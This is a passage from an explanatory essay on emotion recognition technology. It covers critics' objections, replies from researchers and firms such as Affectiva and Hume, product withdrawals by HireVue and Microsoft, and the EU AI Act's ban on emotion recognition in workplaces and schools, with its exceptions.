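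A common defence of emotion recognition is that emotion is only one of many signals in a decision. Os Keyes, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Washington, replied in Tech Monitor that a small contribution can still change the outcome. If the pass mark is 65% and a candidate has 64%, an emotion score that adds two points turns a rejection into an acceptance. If 1,000 candidates have scores spread evenly between 40 and 90, and the emotion score can move each by up to two points, about 80 will be close enough to the pass mark for a nearly worthless signal to decide their outcome.

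Even Ekman, whose theory gave the industry its categories, warns that accurate systems would still do harm. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, he now considers the technology a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated. This is consistent with his theory, because the more people's faces reveal, the more a camera can record that they didn't want to share.

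The University of Michigan School of Information reports that job seekers worried about inaccurate inferences, about companies selling or leaking the results, and about having to put on unnatural expressions for the software. People who build systems that use emotion recognition may be less cautious. Wong and colleagues cite a study of patent applications for workplace emotion recognition, many of which treated the software's output as the truth about a person's internal state and as a basis for hiring, firing or calling the police.

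Critics can overstate their case as well. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer who has studied emotion recognition in China, told Tech Monitor that "overwhelming scientific evidence" shows it doesn't work. That is reasonable if she means reading people's feelings or intentions for the police, but it isn't true of every task, since the commercial products that Dupré and colleagues tested did much better than guessing.

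### Replies from researchers and companies

Many researchers in the field accept the criticism and direct it at the companies. RTInsights' *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation* quotes Elisabeth André, a computer scientist at the University of Augsburg, as saying that "no serious researcher" would claim to know what people think from their facial movements. She was speaking to *MIT Technology Review*, whose article by Chen and Hao is titled *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name*. The exaggeration also harms researchers who are careful about their own claims, because a backlash against interview software can discredit work on pain or driver fatigue.

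Rosalind Picard gave Tech Monitor a similar reply. She said Affectiva, the company she co-founded, had tried to automate the ordinary act of guessing someone's reaction from their face. Inferring an inner state from this went too far, she said, "because it's not the feeling." Clients such as Coca-Cola used the software to test advertisements and compared its output with what viewers reported. She said it would work much less well outside such conditions. She also accepted part of the blame for the confusion over the word "emotion" and suggested that "affect processing" might have caused less trouble.

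Affectiva's own marketing was less careful, offering on its website to detect "nuanced human emotions" and "complex cognitive states", according to Tech Monitor. Yet GotchaMobi's *AI ‘emotion recognition’ can’t be trusted* reports that when the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues appeared, Affectiva's chief executive, Rana el Kaliouby, called it "much in alignment" with the company's work. Companies also replied that they combined facial expressions with other signals. This could help, but the combined system would need its own test, since multimodal models often do worse when signals conflict.

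Hume has responded in the most detail. Six months after announcing a voice AI with emotional intelligence, the company published *Can AI "detect" emotions?* (Brooks, 2024), which answers no. Brooks wrote that the idea of AI detecting emotions "greatly exaggerates AI capabilities", and that Hume's models predict how other people would interpret an expression. Hume AI's *About the Science* tells developers that the labels "should not be treated as direct inferences of emotional experience". In these statements, Hume gives the definition Kang demanded and avoids claiming to read feelings.

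But the careful wording is in the documentation, while the product page still offers to "give your application emotional intelligence". Hume AI also sometimes blurs the distinction between sounding emotional and feeling the emotion. Its article *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* defines emotional meaning as what listeners perceive, then criticizes systems that read only transcripts for missing the clipped delivery that "signaled frustration". A listener's judgement can't establish whether the customer was frustrated or only sounded it.

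The same article replies to critics of Ekman by arguing that six categories were too few and that vocal expression is a continuous space with dozens of distinguishable states. This is a good answer to Crawford's complaint about outdated categories, but it doesn't answer the complaint about inferring feelings, because a finer description still covers only the expression and not what the person feels.

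Some of the companies and researchers want legal limits. The founder of a British firm developing such technology supported AI Now's call for restrictions but wanted them nuanced enough to let useful work continue, according to a news story reposted by Courteville Group. Picard proposed that the law require fully informed consent, ban some uses and protect others, such as health care. She modeled her proposal on US polygraph law, which restricts the test's use because its results depend so much on the circumstances.

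### Withdrawals

Tech Monitor reports that HireVue suspended its use of emotion recognition to assess job candidates. Microsoft committed to removing emotion recognition from its face analysis software. According to Kang, Microsoft did so because scientists don't agree that AI can recognize emotion reliably, and he makes the same objection to recognizing emotion from speech. Criticism may not have caused either decision, since companies also drop products that sell badly or expose them to lawsuits.

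In Europe, the publicly funded project iBorderCtrl tested travellers with an automated lie detector based partly on tiny facial movements. Mattioli and Cabitza report that the technology was withdrawn after criticism of its accuracy, bias and effect on privacy. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office warned companies in 2022 to avoid "emotional analysis" or risk fines, and called the field pseudoscientific.

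The market as a whole did not retreat. Zoom announced plans to analyse users' engagement during video calls, and a start-up called EmotionTrac offered to help law firms predict how juries would react to an argument. Kang warned that speech analysis might replace the face analysis that Microsoft was giving up. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reported that Google DeepMind had licensed Hume's technology and hired Cowen in a deal. Hume closed its older measurement service that June, as its *Expression Measurement API FAQ* had announced, but by December it was offering a new one.

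### The EU ban

The European Union has written some of the critics' arguments into law. According to Mattioli and Cabitza, the European Parliament at first wanted the AI Act to ban emotion recognition in schools, workplaces, law enforcement and immigration control. Lawmakers later limited the ban to schools and workplaces and added exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In its 2023 amendments, the Parliament cited limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three scientific faults that Barrett and colleagues had found in the research on faces. The final text repeats these reasons and adds that people express emotions differently across cultures.

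The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer in the EU can't use software to infer a candidate's emotions from their face or voice. A school can't use a program like 4 Little Trees to infer pupils' emotions from their faces. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of an email.

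Most emotion recognition that remains legal counts as high-risk under the Act, with duties such as managing risks and checking data quality. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties but left the ban in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers. A call centre that tracks its customers' anger therefore has until December 2027 to comply. The Act also requires organizations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, except when detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

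Mattioli and Cabitza find the EU's position somewhat contradictory, because it doubts the science and still permits the technology. The ban protects employees but not customers, whose faces are no easier to read. This distinction makes more sense as a response to unequal power, since an employee or pupil can rarely refuse. But that reasoning doesn't explain why the ban exempts police and border guards, when a traveller at a border is even less able to refuse. The medical exception is also awkward, because in Wong and colleagues' survey most of the papers that cited health care reported tests on acted speech.

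Enforcement may depend on the distinction between expression and feeling, which also separates Hume's documentation from its advertising. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, warned in the 2024 article on AOL that a manager might discipline an employee for sounding grumpy, as long as nobody inferred that the employee was grumpy. The Commission's later guidelines make this harder, because they allow software to observe a smile but not to conclude that the person is happy. Software should therefore be allowed to measure loudness at work but not to label someone "angry". It is less clear whether it may give a score for "frustration" that the seller defines as what an average listener would perceive.
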